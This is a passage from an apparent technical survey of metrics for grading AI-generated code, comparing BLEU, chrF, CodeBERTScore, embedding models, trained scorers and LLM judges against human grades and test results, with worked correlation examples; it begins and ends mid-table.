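| chrF | 8.5% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
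| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| METEOR | 14.2% | 14.8% | 9.3% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 21.0% | 4.7% |

Evtikhiev and Sokolov wanted a score to agree with humans at least 95% of the time. No score reached that level when the gap between two models' scores was less than five points, so they advise against using such a small gap to call one model better than another on CoNaLa. For gaps of five to ten points, only chrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY reached 95%. Above ten points, every score agreed with humans more than 99% of the time. CodeBLEU and RUBY, both designed for code, did no better overall than scores borrowed from translation, but CoNaLa's mostly one-line snippets have little structure to compare.

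The scores did worst when they found no significant difference between two models. The human grades showed one in 65% to 86% of those cases, depending on the score. These figures are probably inflated, because the researchers built the synthetic models by using the human grades to choose which snippets to swap. The human average was therefore bound to change, while the automatic score might not. Many of the models also share most of their snippets, so the 3,300 pairs provide much less evidence than 3,300 independent pairs would.

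The five-point rule doesn't apply to other data. Five points is about a third of the distance between the worst and best model on RUBY, but only a fifth on chrF. The researchers also tested code for cards in the game Hearthstone, where every program follows nearly the same template. A gap of two points was enough there for some scores, including chrF and ROUGE-L, but BLEU still disagreed with humans on about a quarter of the pairs with larger gaps. The Hearthstone test had only two real models, which the human graders could not reliably tell apart.

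The best score can also change with the programming language. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 scores with human judgements of whether security code was correct. Edit distance tracked the judgements best for Python, and exact match tracked them best for assembly, a low-level language where snippets have less room to vary. The versions of BLEU and ROUGE that count four-word sequences did worst for both languages.

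### Measuring correlation on single snippets

Most later papers measure how closely a score follows the human grades of individual snippets, instead of comparing whole models. The grades are noisy, but the noise affects every score, so the scores can still be compared fairly.

To see how the usual measures work, add a fifth candidate to the dictionary task:

```python
# E
[v for v in d.values() if v is not None]
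```

E removes the `None` values but also throws away the keys. The human grades below are invented averages from four graders.

| Candidate | Human grade | BLEU | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4.0 | 0.23 | yes |
| A | 3.0 | 0.80 | no |
| C | 2.5 | 0.88 | no |
| E | 1.0 | 0.44 | no |
| B | 0.0 | 0.00 | no |

*Kendall's tau* looks at every pair of candidates and asks whether the score puts them in the same order as the humans do:

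tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs counted)

Five candidates make ten pairs. BLEU orders six of them correctly and four incorrectly, since it puts A, C and E above D, and C above A.

tau = (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means the score orders about as many pairs correctly as incorrectly. This version leaves out ties. Versions that count them can give noticeably different results when graders use only five grades.

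*Spearman's correlation* compares each candidate's position in the two rankings, so one badly misplaced program costs more than several small swaps. For n candidates without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

D ranks first by human grades and fourth by BLEU, a difference of 3. The two ranks differ by 2 for C, by 1 for E, and by 0 for A and B. The squared differences add up to 14, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

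*Pearson's correlation* uses the numbers themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Here it is 0.43, higher than the other two mainly because B is far below the average on both scales.

When the yardstick is a test result, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, Pearson's correlation goes by the name of *point-biserial correlation*. It can be written as

(M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

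where M₁ and M₀ are the average scores of passing and failing programs, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of programs that pass. The only passing program, D, has a BLEU score of 0.23, and the failing ones average 0.53. The result is −0.36, so in this small example a higher BLEU score makes it less likely that a program is correct, even though BLEU has a positive correlation with the human grades.

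On the real CoNaLa grades, Zhou and colleagues report a tau of 0.47 for chrF, 0.41 for CrystalBLEU, 0.37 for BLEU and 0.35 for CodeBLEU. This fits the earlier finding that chrF was the best of the six metrics.

Correlations from different papers are hard to compare, even when the human grades are the same. Zhou and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.60 for BLEU, while *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* reports 0.37. The two papers also disagree about whether a form of chrF does better than CodeBERTScore, the embedding score Zhou and colleagues introduced. They may have used different versions of the scores, different snippets or different ways of grouping them. A new score therefore needs to be compared with the old ones in a single experiment, using the same code and data.

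### Comparing within one task or across tasks

The grouping matters because a score can be good at telling easy tasks from hard ones and useless at choosing between two answers to the same task. Suppose there are two tasks with two outputs each:

| Output | Human grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, first output | 4 | 0.85 |
| Easy task, second output | 3 | 0.90 |
| Hard task, first output | 1 | 0.20 |
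| Hard task, second output | 0 | 0.30 |

Within each task, the score puts the two outputs in the wrong order, so tau is −1. Pooling all four outputs gives six pairs. The two pairs within tasks are still in the wrong order, but the four that pair an output from the easy task with one from the hard task are in the right order, so tau rises to (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

Someone picking the best of several candidates for one task needs the correlation within tasks. The pooled correlation matters when a single cut-off has to work for every task, for example if a team sends every program that scores below 0.5 back for another attempt. The tests on whole models are better than either correlation for comparing two models.

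Zhou and colleagues calculate tau only between outputs for the same task. If a paper reports "the correlation with human judgement" without saying how the outputs were grouped, readers can't tell which kind of success the correlation shows.

### Why absolute scores mislead

The size of a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the score behaves. The CrystalBLEU paper had proposed a measure called *distinguishability*, which seemed to avoid the need for human grades. It is the average similarity of pairs of programs that solve the same problem, divided by the average similarity of pairs that solve different problems. A good score should give much higher values to pairs that solve the same problem, which makes the ratio large.

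Zhou and colleagues tried this on nearly 7,000 programs from a coding competition site. On the Java programs, distinguishability was 5.96 for CrystalBLEU and 9.56 for CodeBERTScore. They then showed that the result was easy to manipulate, since taking a large power of each CodeBERTScore value raised its distinguishability to 120,000.

Suppose every matching pair scores 0.9 and every other pair scores 0.3, a ratio of 3. Squaring the scores gives 0.81 and 0.09, a ratio of 9, and raising them to the tenth power gives a ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The higher ratio doesn't help anyone choose between programs, because raising positive scores to the same positive power doesn't change their order.

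Zhou and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare scores by how they rank programs. Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation depend only on rank, so transformations that preserve the ranking don't affect them. Some of these transformations do change Pearson's correlation. In the five-candidate example, cubing the BLEU scores lowers Pearson's correlation from 0.43 to 0.33, while tau stays at 0.2.

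### Newer records of what programmers prefer

The CoNaLa grades are mostly for short snippets from weak models. The baseline averaged below 9 out of 100, so a score can do fairly well on this data just by separating relevant code from nonsense. Newer datasets cover better code and more realistic work, but in most of them people chose between two programs instead of grading each one.

The largest recent example is BigCodeArena. In five months, Zhuo and colleagues collected 14,123 conversations in which users asked two models for the same program. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run. The site hid the models' names until after the vote and showed both results together so that a faster model would have no advantage. The ten models date from early 2025 or before. Each vote comes from the person who held the conversation, so we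 can't tell from the votes how often another programmer would have agreed.

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) checked whether annotators agreed with developers' real choices. They collected about 500 choices in each of three settings and had annotators judge 30 examples from each. The annotators' majority agreed with the original developer on 83% of code completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers. Random guessing would average 50%, but with only 30 examples it would reach 67% about one time in twenty. The annotators may have lacked context that the developers had from knowing their own projects.

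For the completions, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases where the developer chose the second of the two displayed suggestions. Developers may accept the first without looking at the second, and a choice made that way is not evidence of preference.

Agreement is lower still when both programs work and only the style differs. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts rate 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that differed in comments, modularity, readability or efficiency. All the experts had passed a test of whether they could see such differences. Three of them rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one snippet to strongly preferring the other. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for two people choosing at random. The researchers did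 not report a standard agreement coefficient, because they were studying taste and did not expect a single right answer. Their results are a good reason to keep style out of human grades that are meant to measure how nearly right a program is.

Some datasets with "preference" in the name contain no human choices. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) builds its pairs automatically, contrasting the most and least efficient solutions to a problem for efficiency, and the shortest and longest for conciseness. Testing a score against those pairs doesn't measure whether programmers would agree with it.

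None of these datasets can directly replace the CoNaLa grades, because they record which of two programs someone preferred and don't include the reference solution that a similarity score needs. A team that wants to grade the output of current models may have to collect its own grades, but it doesn't need to grade everything. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of code review, had people judge a random 10% of the review comments its models wrote, then used a weighted kappa to compare several automatic scores with those judgements before choosing one.

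## Computing a similarity score from embeddings

Candidate D is correct, but text-overlap scores give it a low grade because it uses `filter`. An embedding score is meant to avoid this by comparing vectors that a neural network produces for the parts of each program, so two programs can match even if they share few words.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a piece of text. The network first splits a program into tokens, some of which are punctuation marks. A *token embedding* represents one token, and a *whole-program embedding* represents the entire program.

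The network computes each token's embedding from both the token and the code around it, so in the reference solution, the `v` in `if v is not None` gets different numbers from the `v` in `k: v`.

Much of the research uses CodeBERT, a small model from 2020 that represents each token with 768 numbers. It learned largely by predicting hidden tokens, so tokens that fit in the same places tend to get similar embeddings. This helps when two programs use different words for the same thing, but `<` and `>` also fit in the same places, and swapping them usually breaks a program.

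*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings, where the length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The highest value is 1, for embeddings that point in the same direction, and the lowest is −1.

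### How CodeBERTScore works

The best-known embedding score for code is CodeBERTScore, which Zhou and colleagues adapted in 2023 from BERTScore, a score for machine translation. In one of their examples, the Java reference solution finds an item's position in a list. One candidate is almost a copy of the reference but returns only true or false, while another returns the right position using a different kind of loop. BLEU and CrystalBLEU score the incorrect candidate higher, but CodeBERTScore scores the correct one higher.

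The calculation goes as follows:

1. Join the task description to the reference solution and, separately, to the candidate.
2. Run each joined text through the encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, to get one embedding per token.
3. Drop the embeddings of the task description and of punctuation, but keep arithmetic signs. The description has already had its effect, because it was part of the context for the code.
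4. Compute the cosine similarity between every remaining reference token and every remaining candidate token. This gives a matrix.
5. For each token, find its best match in the other program.
6. Average the best matches, once for the candidate's tokens and once for the reference's.

Suppose that three reference tokens and two candidate tokens are left after step 3, with these similarities:

| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Best match |
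|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reference token 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best match | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

*Precision* is the average over the candidate's tokens, and it falls when the candidate contains things the reference lacks. *Recall* is the average over the reference's tokens, and it falls when the candidate leaves something out.

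precision P = (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85

recall R = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.77

Two formulas combine them. F1 treats them equally, and F3 treats recall as three times as important:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 0.81

F3 = 10PR/(9P + R) = 0.77

Reference tokens 2 and 3 both have their best match in candidate token 2. The method allows one candidate token to match several reference tokens.

An optional step gives rare tokens more weight than common ones, for much the same reason that CrystalBLEU ignores common word sequences.

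For the dictionary task, the reference solution has 13 words, excluding punctuation. C lacks one of them (`not`) and A lacks three (`is not None`). Suppose every shared word matches perfectly and each missing word's best match has a similarity of 0.8. Precision is then 1 for both candidates. C's recall is 12.8/13 and its F1 is 0.99, while A's recall is 12.4/13 and its F1 is 0.98. C scores higher, as it did with BLEU and edit similarity. In practice, removing `not` would also change the embeddings of the words around it, which would lower C's score somewhat, possibly below A's, depending on the encoder.

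### What a raw score of 0.8 means

An F1 of 0.81 looks like a good grade, but unrelated programs get nearly as much. When Zhou and colleagues scored random pairs of unrelated programs, the average was 0.78 for Java and 0.76 for C++. They suggest rescaling the scores so that this baseline, b, becomes 0:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

With the Java baseline, the unrounded F1 of 0.806 becomes (0.806 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.12. The score of the candidate in the matrix is 12% of the way from the average score for an unrelated program to a perfect score. A raw score near 0.8 in Java is almost no evidence that a program is good, and it doesn't mean that the program is 80% right.

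Rescaling does not affect Kendall's tau, but it changes distinguishability. CodeBERTScore's distinguishability of 9.56 for Java must come from rescaled scores, because raw scores with a baseline of 0.78 could not give a ratio above about 1.3.

The baseline also depends on the encoder and its settings, so a team that changes either needs to measure it again by scoring pairs of programs written for different tasks and averaging the results. Because the baseline is only an average, some unrelated pairs will still score well above 0 after rescaling. Checking how widely the scores of unrelated pairs vary helps in choosing a cut-off.

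### Settings and their effects

Zhou and colleagues publish CodeBERTScore as a Python package. One call returns all four numbers:

```python
precision, recall, f1, f3 = code_bert_score.score(
    cands=candidates, refs=references,
    lang="python", sources=task_descriptions)
```

The `sources` argument is optional, and leaving it out removes the task description from the calculation. Two papers can therefore both report "CodeBERTScore" values that were calculated differently.

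In the original experiments, adding the task description raised tau with human grades slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52. The gain was about the size of the variation between the three parts of the researchers' data.

The choice of layer also matters. An encoder processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces its own token embeddings. Correlation with test results generally rose with depth, peaked before the last layer and then fell. The best layer varied by language. The researchers checked against human grades or test results and chose layer 7 for CoNaLa and Java, 9 for Python, 10 for C++ and 11 for JavaScript. A team that has neither for its own code can't tune the layer, so it may not get correlations as high as the published ones.

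The package comes with a separate encoder for each of five languages. Each is a version of CodeBERT trained for another million steps on code in that language. These specialised encoders usually did better on HumanEval, but the original CodeBERT came close, which suggests it may also work for languages that have no encoder of their own.

The researchers used F1 for human grades and F3 for test results. F3 penalizes extra code less than F1 does. If we swap the candidate and the reference in the matrix, so that the candidate has the extra token, F1 stays at 0.81 but F3 rises from 0.77 to 0.84. F3 suits grading drafts, because deleting a line is usually easier than writing one, but it is a poor choice if the extra line could do damage.

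### Correlations in 2023 and since

CodeBERTScore had a tau of 0.517 with the CoNaLa human grades, compared with 0.470 for chrF, the best of the older scores. The lead is about twice the variation between the three parts of the data, so it is probably real, at least for the short snippets of 2022.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the scores with HumanEval test results for programs that Codex wrote in four languages. The table shows Kendall's tau.

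| Language | CodeBERTScore | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.553 | 0.558 | 0.532 |
| C++ | 0.327 | 0.301 | 0.319 |
| Python | 0.422 | 0.418 | 0.394 |
| JavaScript | 0.319 | 0.324 | 0.302 |

METEOR, a 2005 translation metric, is slightly ahead of CodeBERTScore in Java and JavaScript. CodeBERTScore leads in Python by 0.004, but its results there varied by 0.09 between parts of the data. Averaged over the four languages, CodeBERTScore scores 0.405 and METEOR 0.400. On this evidence, CodeBERTScore's neural network added very little for predicting whether a program passes its tests. Naik's 2024 audit examines this question more closely.

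Later tests are less favourable. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) uses pairs of Python programs made from MBPP. In some pairs, the second program does the same thing as the first but has new variable names, a different kind of loop or some dead code. In others, it does something different, often because one operator was changed. One of these changes swaps `is` and `is not`, which is the mistake in C.

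A good score should rank equivalent pairs above non-equivalent ones. The researchers measured this with average precision, where 100 is perfect. About 43% of the pairs are equivalent, so a random ranking would score about 43. CodeBERTScore scored 47, while chrF and the original BERTScore, whose encoder was trained on ordinary language, both scored 55. The benchmark is designed to be hard for scores that rely on surface similarity, but some of the non-equivalent pairs were two unrelated programs, which should be easy to spot.

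*Beyond Text Matching* (2026) uses CodeBERTScore as one of the baselines for the specialised job of making compiled programs readable to people again. CodeBERTScore's correlations with expert judgement ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, depending on the task and the type of correlation.

### Two ways to delete a folder

To show that CodeBERTScore can match different words with the same meaning, Zhou and colleagues compare `os.rmdir(folder)` with `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, two calls that they describe as achieving the same goal. They also rank three candidates by similarity to `shutil.rmtree(folder)`. CodeBERTScore puts `os.rmdir(folder)` first, `os.rmdir(f)` second and `(folder)`, which does nothing, last. chrF also puts `os.rmdir(folder)` first, but it ranks `(folder)` above `os.rmdir(f)`.

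But the two commands do different things. As a Real Python tutorial explains, `os.rmdir` raises an error if the folder contains anything. `shutil.rmtree` deletes an entire directory tree, according to the Python documentation's *shutil* page. The top-ranked candidate, `os.rmdir(folder)`, would fail a test that put one file in the folder.

The ranking is still sensible as partial credit, because replacing one function call is quick, but it isn't evidence that the score can identify programs that do the same thing. The paper's other example, `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5`, is much closer to equivalent, although for negative numbers the first raises an error and the second returns a complex number.

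The error in the folder example is more serious if the two commands swap roles. Suppose the task is to remove a folder only if it is empty. The reference solution is `os.rmdir(folder)`, and the candidate is `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, which would silently delete the user's files. Swapping the reference and the candidate exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. Apart from any small effect of the task description, the candidate that deletes the files gets the same grade as the one that stops with a harmless error.

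### One embedding per program

A simpler method turns each program into a single embedding and takes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, describe the usual ways to get that single embedding. Models such as CodeBERT put a special marker at the start of the text, and the marker's embedding can represent the whole program. With other models, people average the token embeddings from the last layer, or take the largest value in each dimension across those embeddings.

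The main advantage of embeddings is speed when comparing many programs. Li and colleagues point out that a model that takes in two programs at once needs N(N − 1)/2 runs to compare N programs with one another, or 499,500 for 1,000 programs. An embedding model needs only 1,000 runs because it processes each program once. This speedup matters for search or finding duplicates, but much less for grading, where each candidate usually has only one reference solution.

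The disadvantage is that one list of numbers has to represent the whole program. Li and colleagues found that existing models struggled to tell whether two programs do the same thing, especially when the programs look alike but behave differently, as C and the reference solution do. Training the models on such examples improved them.

Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, compared whole-program embeddings with human opinion. Fifteen graduate students in computer science rated the similarity of 100 pairs of programs. The researchers then calculated how closely three automatic measures followed the ratings:

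| Measure | Pearson's correlation with the students |
|---|---|
| Whole-program embeddings | 0.518 |
| SourcererCC, a tool that finds copied code by comparing tokens | 0.545 |
| GPT-4, prompted to rate similarity from 1 to 5 | 0.768 |

With 100 pairs, the difference between SourcererCC and the embedding measure is too small to be meaningful, although SourcererCC can only classify a pair as "copy" or "not a copy". GPT-4's lead is much too large to be due to chance. The paper labels the embedding measure "CodeBERT", but the encoder was a different small model, trained for code search.

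The students rated how similar two programs were, without guidelines, and nobody asked them which was closer to correct. Their ratings are therefore only indirect evidence about grading. Embeddings might match human grades like those collected for CoNaLa better or worse than they match these ratings.

The study also shows that whole-program scores cluster near the top of the scale. For one set of HumanEval solutions from a small CodeLlama model, the average similarity was 94 out of 100 by embeddings and 32 by GPT-4. As with CodeBERTScore, the raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

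In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) use whole-program embeddings without any reference solution. They have a model write a program, sample ten more for the same task, and measure the average cosine similarity between the first and the others. The idea is that a model is more likely to be right if it keeps writing much the same program. They convert the average to a scale from 0 to 1 by halving it and adding a half, so a cosine of 0.78 becomes 0.89 and scores look even higher than before. In 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the best predictor of passing the tests was a method that asked a language model whether the programs would behave the same, so embedding similarity came first in at most four.

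Embeddings can also help human graders without producing a grade. Johnson-Yu, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *SimGrade*, found that people marking programming exams were more accurate when they had recently seen a similar answer. They propose using embeddings to put similar answers next to each other. In a simulation, this cut the average grading error from 10.2% to as little as 2.7%. They assumed that the link between similarity and accuracy would hold under the new order, so the method still needs a trial with real graders.

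### Current embedding models

CodeBERT is now far behind the best embedding models. Open models from 2025 and 2026 include Qwen3 Embedding, Nomic Embed Code and Jina Code Embeddings. Google sells access to Gemini Embedding 2, and Mistral sells access to Codestral Embed.

*Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* (Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina, 2026) compared 17 models on finding programs that match a given program. The table shows what percentage of the top 20 results on MultiPL-E, and of the top 50 on the other datasets, were correct matches.

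| What counts as a match | CodeBERT | Qwen3 Embedding, 600M | Qwen3 Embedding, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same problem (CodeNet, Python) | 28 | 97 | 99 |
| Solves the same problem (xCodeEval, Java) | 5 | 93 | 98 |
| Near-copy with some statements changed (BigCloneBench, Java) | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Solves the same problem and passes its tests (MultiPL-E, Java) | 80 | 96 | 96 |

The gains in the first two rows are very large, and they come mostly from training the newer models to place matching texts close together. Qwen3 Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model made for writing code, scored only 52 on the Python test, far below the 600-million-parameter embedding model.

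All the programs in the datasets for these two rows are correct, so the results don't show that the models can tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The models only had to identify which problem each program was solving, which is already known in grading.

MultiPL-E comes closer to grading, since the query is a correct program and the collection includes failing ones. But the problems in this test had an average of 42.7 passing programs each, out of at most 50, so a model that recognised the problem and then picked among its programs at random would score about 85. A score of 96 suggests that passing programs tend to lie closer than failing ones to another correct program, but the high score from random picking leaves little room to show it. Venuta and colleagues themselves say that scores on this dataset are too close to the maximum to separate the models.

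In the BigCloneBench row, CodeBERT beats both newer models at finding programs that are the same apart from a few statements. This should worry anyone who wants to grade near-correct code. One explanation the researchers offer is that strong models ignore the small differences in wording that this test depends on.

*ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) directly tested whether current models can distinguish correct programs from ones with small mistakes. It used 939 Python tasks, each with a correct program and up to four wrong versions, each a single edit away from it. The models had to find the correct program from the task description. The table shows how often the best of the 23 set-ups, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked a correct program first. The last column gives the score for a model that always found the right task but then chose at random among that task's programs.

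| Wrong versions in the collection | Correct program ranked first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |

The model is only slightly better than chance. The correct program and its highest-scoring wrong version typically differed by about 0.002 in cosine similarity, with the wrong version usually scoring higher. Bigger edits were no easier to detect, and wrong comparisons, such as `<` for `<=`, caused scoring errors slightly more often than other mistakes.

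When grading against a reference solution, a candidate identical to the reference would get a perfect score, and any edit would lower it. This is a problem when a correct candidate looks different from the reference, as D does, and a wrong one looks almost the same, as C does. If a one-word change barely alters an embedding, C's embedding will be very close to the reference's, and D's will have to be even closer for D to score higher.

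These tests all measure search, and no published work seems to compare the newer models' scores with programmers' grades of generated code. Ghoummaid and colleagues trained an embedding model for grading in 2025, but built it on the older CodeBERT. Anyone who wants to grade with a newer model should first check its scores against a sample of human grades, and test CodeBERTScore and chrF on the same sample.

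Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. On the single machine that Venuta and colleagues used, the larger Qwen3 model processed 9 kilobytes of code per second and CodeBERT processed 105. If each program is about a kilobyte, the larger model would take around an hour to process the 32,800 HumanEval samples from the Codex study.

Hosted models also normally return one embedding for the whole text, which makes CodeBERTScore's token matching impossible. The provider can change the model at any time, which would change the grades. Kapoor and Khan saved all their embeddings so that others can repeat the scoring.

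### Long programs, multi-file changes and several references

Every encoder has a maximum input length. Li and colleagues list 514 tokens for CodeBERT, about 8,000 for OpenAI's embedding models and about 16,000 for CodeLlama. CodeBERTScore adds the task description to each program, which leaves less room for the code. Software often cuts off whatever doesn't fit, and a mistake in the missing part then has no effect on the grade. It is therefore worth counting tokens before scoring, and reporting how many programs were too long.

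Even when a program fits within the model's input limit, it can be so long that a small mistake barely changes the score. If one word's best match falls from 1 to 0.8, recall drops by 0.015 in a program of 13 words, but by only 0.0004 in a program of 500. Comparing the programs function by function would make the mistake easier to see, especially if the report gives the lowest score as well as the average. This only works if the two programs divide the work into similar functions.

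Changes to an existing project are even harder to grade. Suppose the reference solution changes 10 lines of a 1,000-line file. A candidate that changes nothing shares 99% of its lines with the reference version, so comparing whole files would give it nearly full marks. Comparing only the changed functions avoids this, but leaves the context that explains them out of the encoder's input. A correct fix may also be in a different file from the reference fix, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

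Code-search results give little reason to expect that embeddings can grade multi-file changes well. In *CORE-Bench* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 Embedding scored 72.7 out of 100 on the benchmark's basic code-search tasks, but 18.3 on finding the code that needs to change to resolve a reported issue. The benchmark tests search rather than grading, but a grader of multi-file changes would need much the same ability to connect a problem with the code that fixes it.

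When a task has several reference solutions, the BERTScore software, by Zhang and Kishore among others, scores a candidate against each one and keeps the highest score. Averaging the scores would penalise a candidate for not resembling every solution. If D were a second reference solution for the dictionary task, a candidate written with `filter` would match it closely and would not be penalised for differing from the first.

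Adding a reference can raise a candidate's score but never lower it, so tasks with more references tend to have higher scores. This also applies to wrong programs, which have more references they might resemble. Two models' averages are comparable only if both were graded against the same set of references.

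## Training or prompting a code model to give the grade

A model can also be trained or prompted to grade programs directly, whereas CodeBERT was not trained to tell which programs work. A *trained scorer* is a code model that learns to output a grade from labelled examples, and it needs thousands of them. An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to grade a program. It needs no labels, but it costs much more per program.

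### CodeScore and the pass ratio

In *CodeScore*, Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained a small code model to estimate a program's pass ratio without running it. The model takes the candidate program together with the reference solution, the task description or both. It outputs the estimated pass ratio and the probability that the program runs without crashing. The probability distinguishes programs that crash from those that run but give only wrong answers, since both have a pass ratio of 0.

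Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = (estimated pass ratio − true pass ratio)² − log(probability given to what really happened)

Candidate A runs and passes two of its three tests. If the model estimates a pass ratio of 0.9 and a 95% chance of running, the loss is 0.054 + 0.051, or about 0.11.

To get true pass ratios, Dong and colleagues built datasets by running a lot of code. For MBPP-Eval, they collected about 24 candidate programs per MBPP task from models such as Codex and CodeGen. They also raised the number of tests per task from 3 to 102 by generating inputs of the right type and recording the reference solution's outputs. The dataset has 15,679 training examples and 3,000 test examples. Only 7.6% of the programs in the test set pass every test, so a scorer trained on this data learns mostly from the failures of weak, old models.

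The next table shows Spearman's correlation with the true pass ratio. APPS is a collection of problems, many of them hard, from coding sites, and HE-Eval is built from HumanEval. The last column shows how well the benchmark's own few tests predicted the result of the full set.

| Dataset | CodeScore, with description and reference | Best older score | Running the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
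| APPS-Eval | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| MBPP-Eval | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| HE-Eval | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

CodeScore performs much better than the older scores, even on HE-Eval, which it was not trained on. But running a handful of tests worked better still on the two sets of simple tasks, so a scorer like this makes sense mainly where there are no tests to run.

It also did badly in the equivalence test by Maveli and colleagues. Its average precision was 46, little better than a random ranking's and well below chrF's.

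### MATCH and its two loss functions

*MATCH*, a method from Bosch, needs no reference solution when it grades code, so it doesn't lower a candidate's grade for differing from one particular solution. One network turns the task description into an embedding, another does the same for the candidate, and a further layer maps both into a shared space. The grade is the cosine similarity of the two resulting embeddings, from −1 to 1.

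Ghoummaid and colleagues use a different loss for each kind of label. With pass or fail labels:

- correct program: loss = 1 − f
- incorrect program: loss = max(0, f − m)

The margin m is a fixed number that the researchers choose. With human grades y on a scale from 0 to S:

loss = ((1 + f)/2 − y/S)²

Suppose f is 0.7 for candidate A and m is 0.2. A fails its tests, so the first method gives it a loss of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and training lowers f to 0.2. If programmers gave A a 3 out of 4, the second method gives it a loss of (0.85 − 0.75)² = 0.01, and training lowers f only to 0.5.

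This matters a great deal for partial credit. With pass or fail labels, A and B have the same target, any score below the margin, and the loss doesn't reward the model for scoring A above B. MATCH gave 0.77 to a Python function with a small bug in how it handles capital letters, and the paper presents this as an example of recognising potential. But the function's label was 0, so the model was trained to score such programs low. It may have missed the bug.

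| Labels | Measure | MATCH | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval tests, Python | Kendall's tau | 0.668 | 0.464, CodeBERTScore |
| MBPP-Eval pass ratios | Kendall's tau | 0.374 | 0.341, CodeScore without a reference |
| CoNaLa human grades | Kendall's tau | 0.568 | 0.577, CodeBERTScore |
| CoNaLa human grades | Spearman's correlation | 0.721 | 0.662, CodeBERTScore |

Much of the large lead on HumanEval may come from how Ghoummaid and colleagues split the data. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and the dataset contains nearly 200 Codex programs for each. The researchers made five random splits of the complete dataset into training, validation and test parts, and the paper doesn't say whether they kept all the programs for one task in the same part. If they shuffled the programs individually, almost every task in the test part also appeared in training, with dozens of labelled answers.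 The model could then learn what right answers to that task look like, which wouldn't help it grade answers to a new task. Splitting the data by task would show whether this explains the lead.

The MBPP-Eval result is also uncertain because it depends on which version of CodeScore MATCH is compared with. MATCH's Spearman correlation there was 0.516, against 0.488 for the version of CodeScore that Ghoummaid and colleagues ran. With the same inputs, Dong and colleagues had reported 0.572 for CodeScore trained on all three input formats together and 0.449 for CodeScore trained on descriptions alone.

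On CoNaLa, the difference in Kendall's tau between MATCH and CodeBERTScore is much smaller than the variation between splits, which was about 0.07. MATCH's lead in Spearman's correlation is more convincing, at about twice the variation. However, MATCH was trained on CoNaLa grades, unlike CodeBERTScore.

MATCH needs no tests to grade code, but the correctness labels it was trained on came from running tests. A team with a lot of untested COBOL would have to write tests for enough programs to train on, or pay programmers to grade those programs. The computing costs little by comparison, since all the experiments together took 240 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

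### ICE-Score

Prompting an LLM to grade code requires no training labels. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) uses a four-part prompt: a general instruction, the grading criterion, three steps to follow, and the task with the candidate code. A reference solution is optional. The LLM replies with a whole number from 0 to 4. For usefulness, the criterion follows the scale the CoNaLa graders used. For correctness, 0 means the program would fail every possible test and 4 means it would pass them all, but the LLM has to estimate this without being given any tests.

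ICE-Score's tau against the CoNaLa grades was 0.556 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 0.612 with GPT-4, compared with about 0.50 for CodeBERTScore. On HumanEval, its tau against test results averaged 0.336 across four languages, compared with 0.253 for the best older score. Showing the judge the reference solution made almost no difference to these within-task figures, but it raised tau from 0.313 to 0.409 when Zhuo pooled the programs from all the HumanEval tasks.

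Other researchers got much lower figures from the same method:

| Study | Judge | ICE-Score, tau on CoNaLa | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
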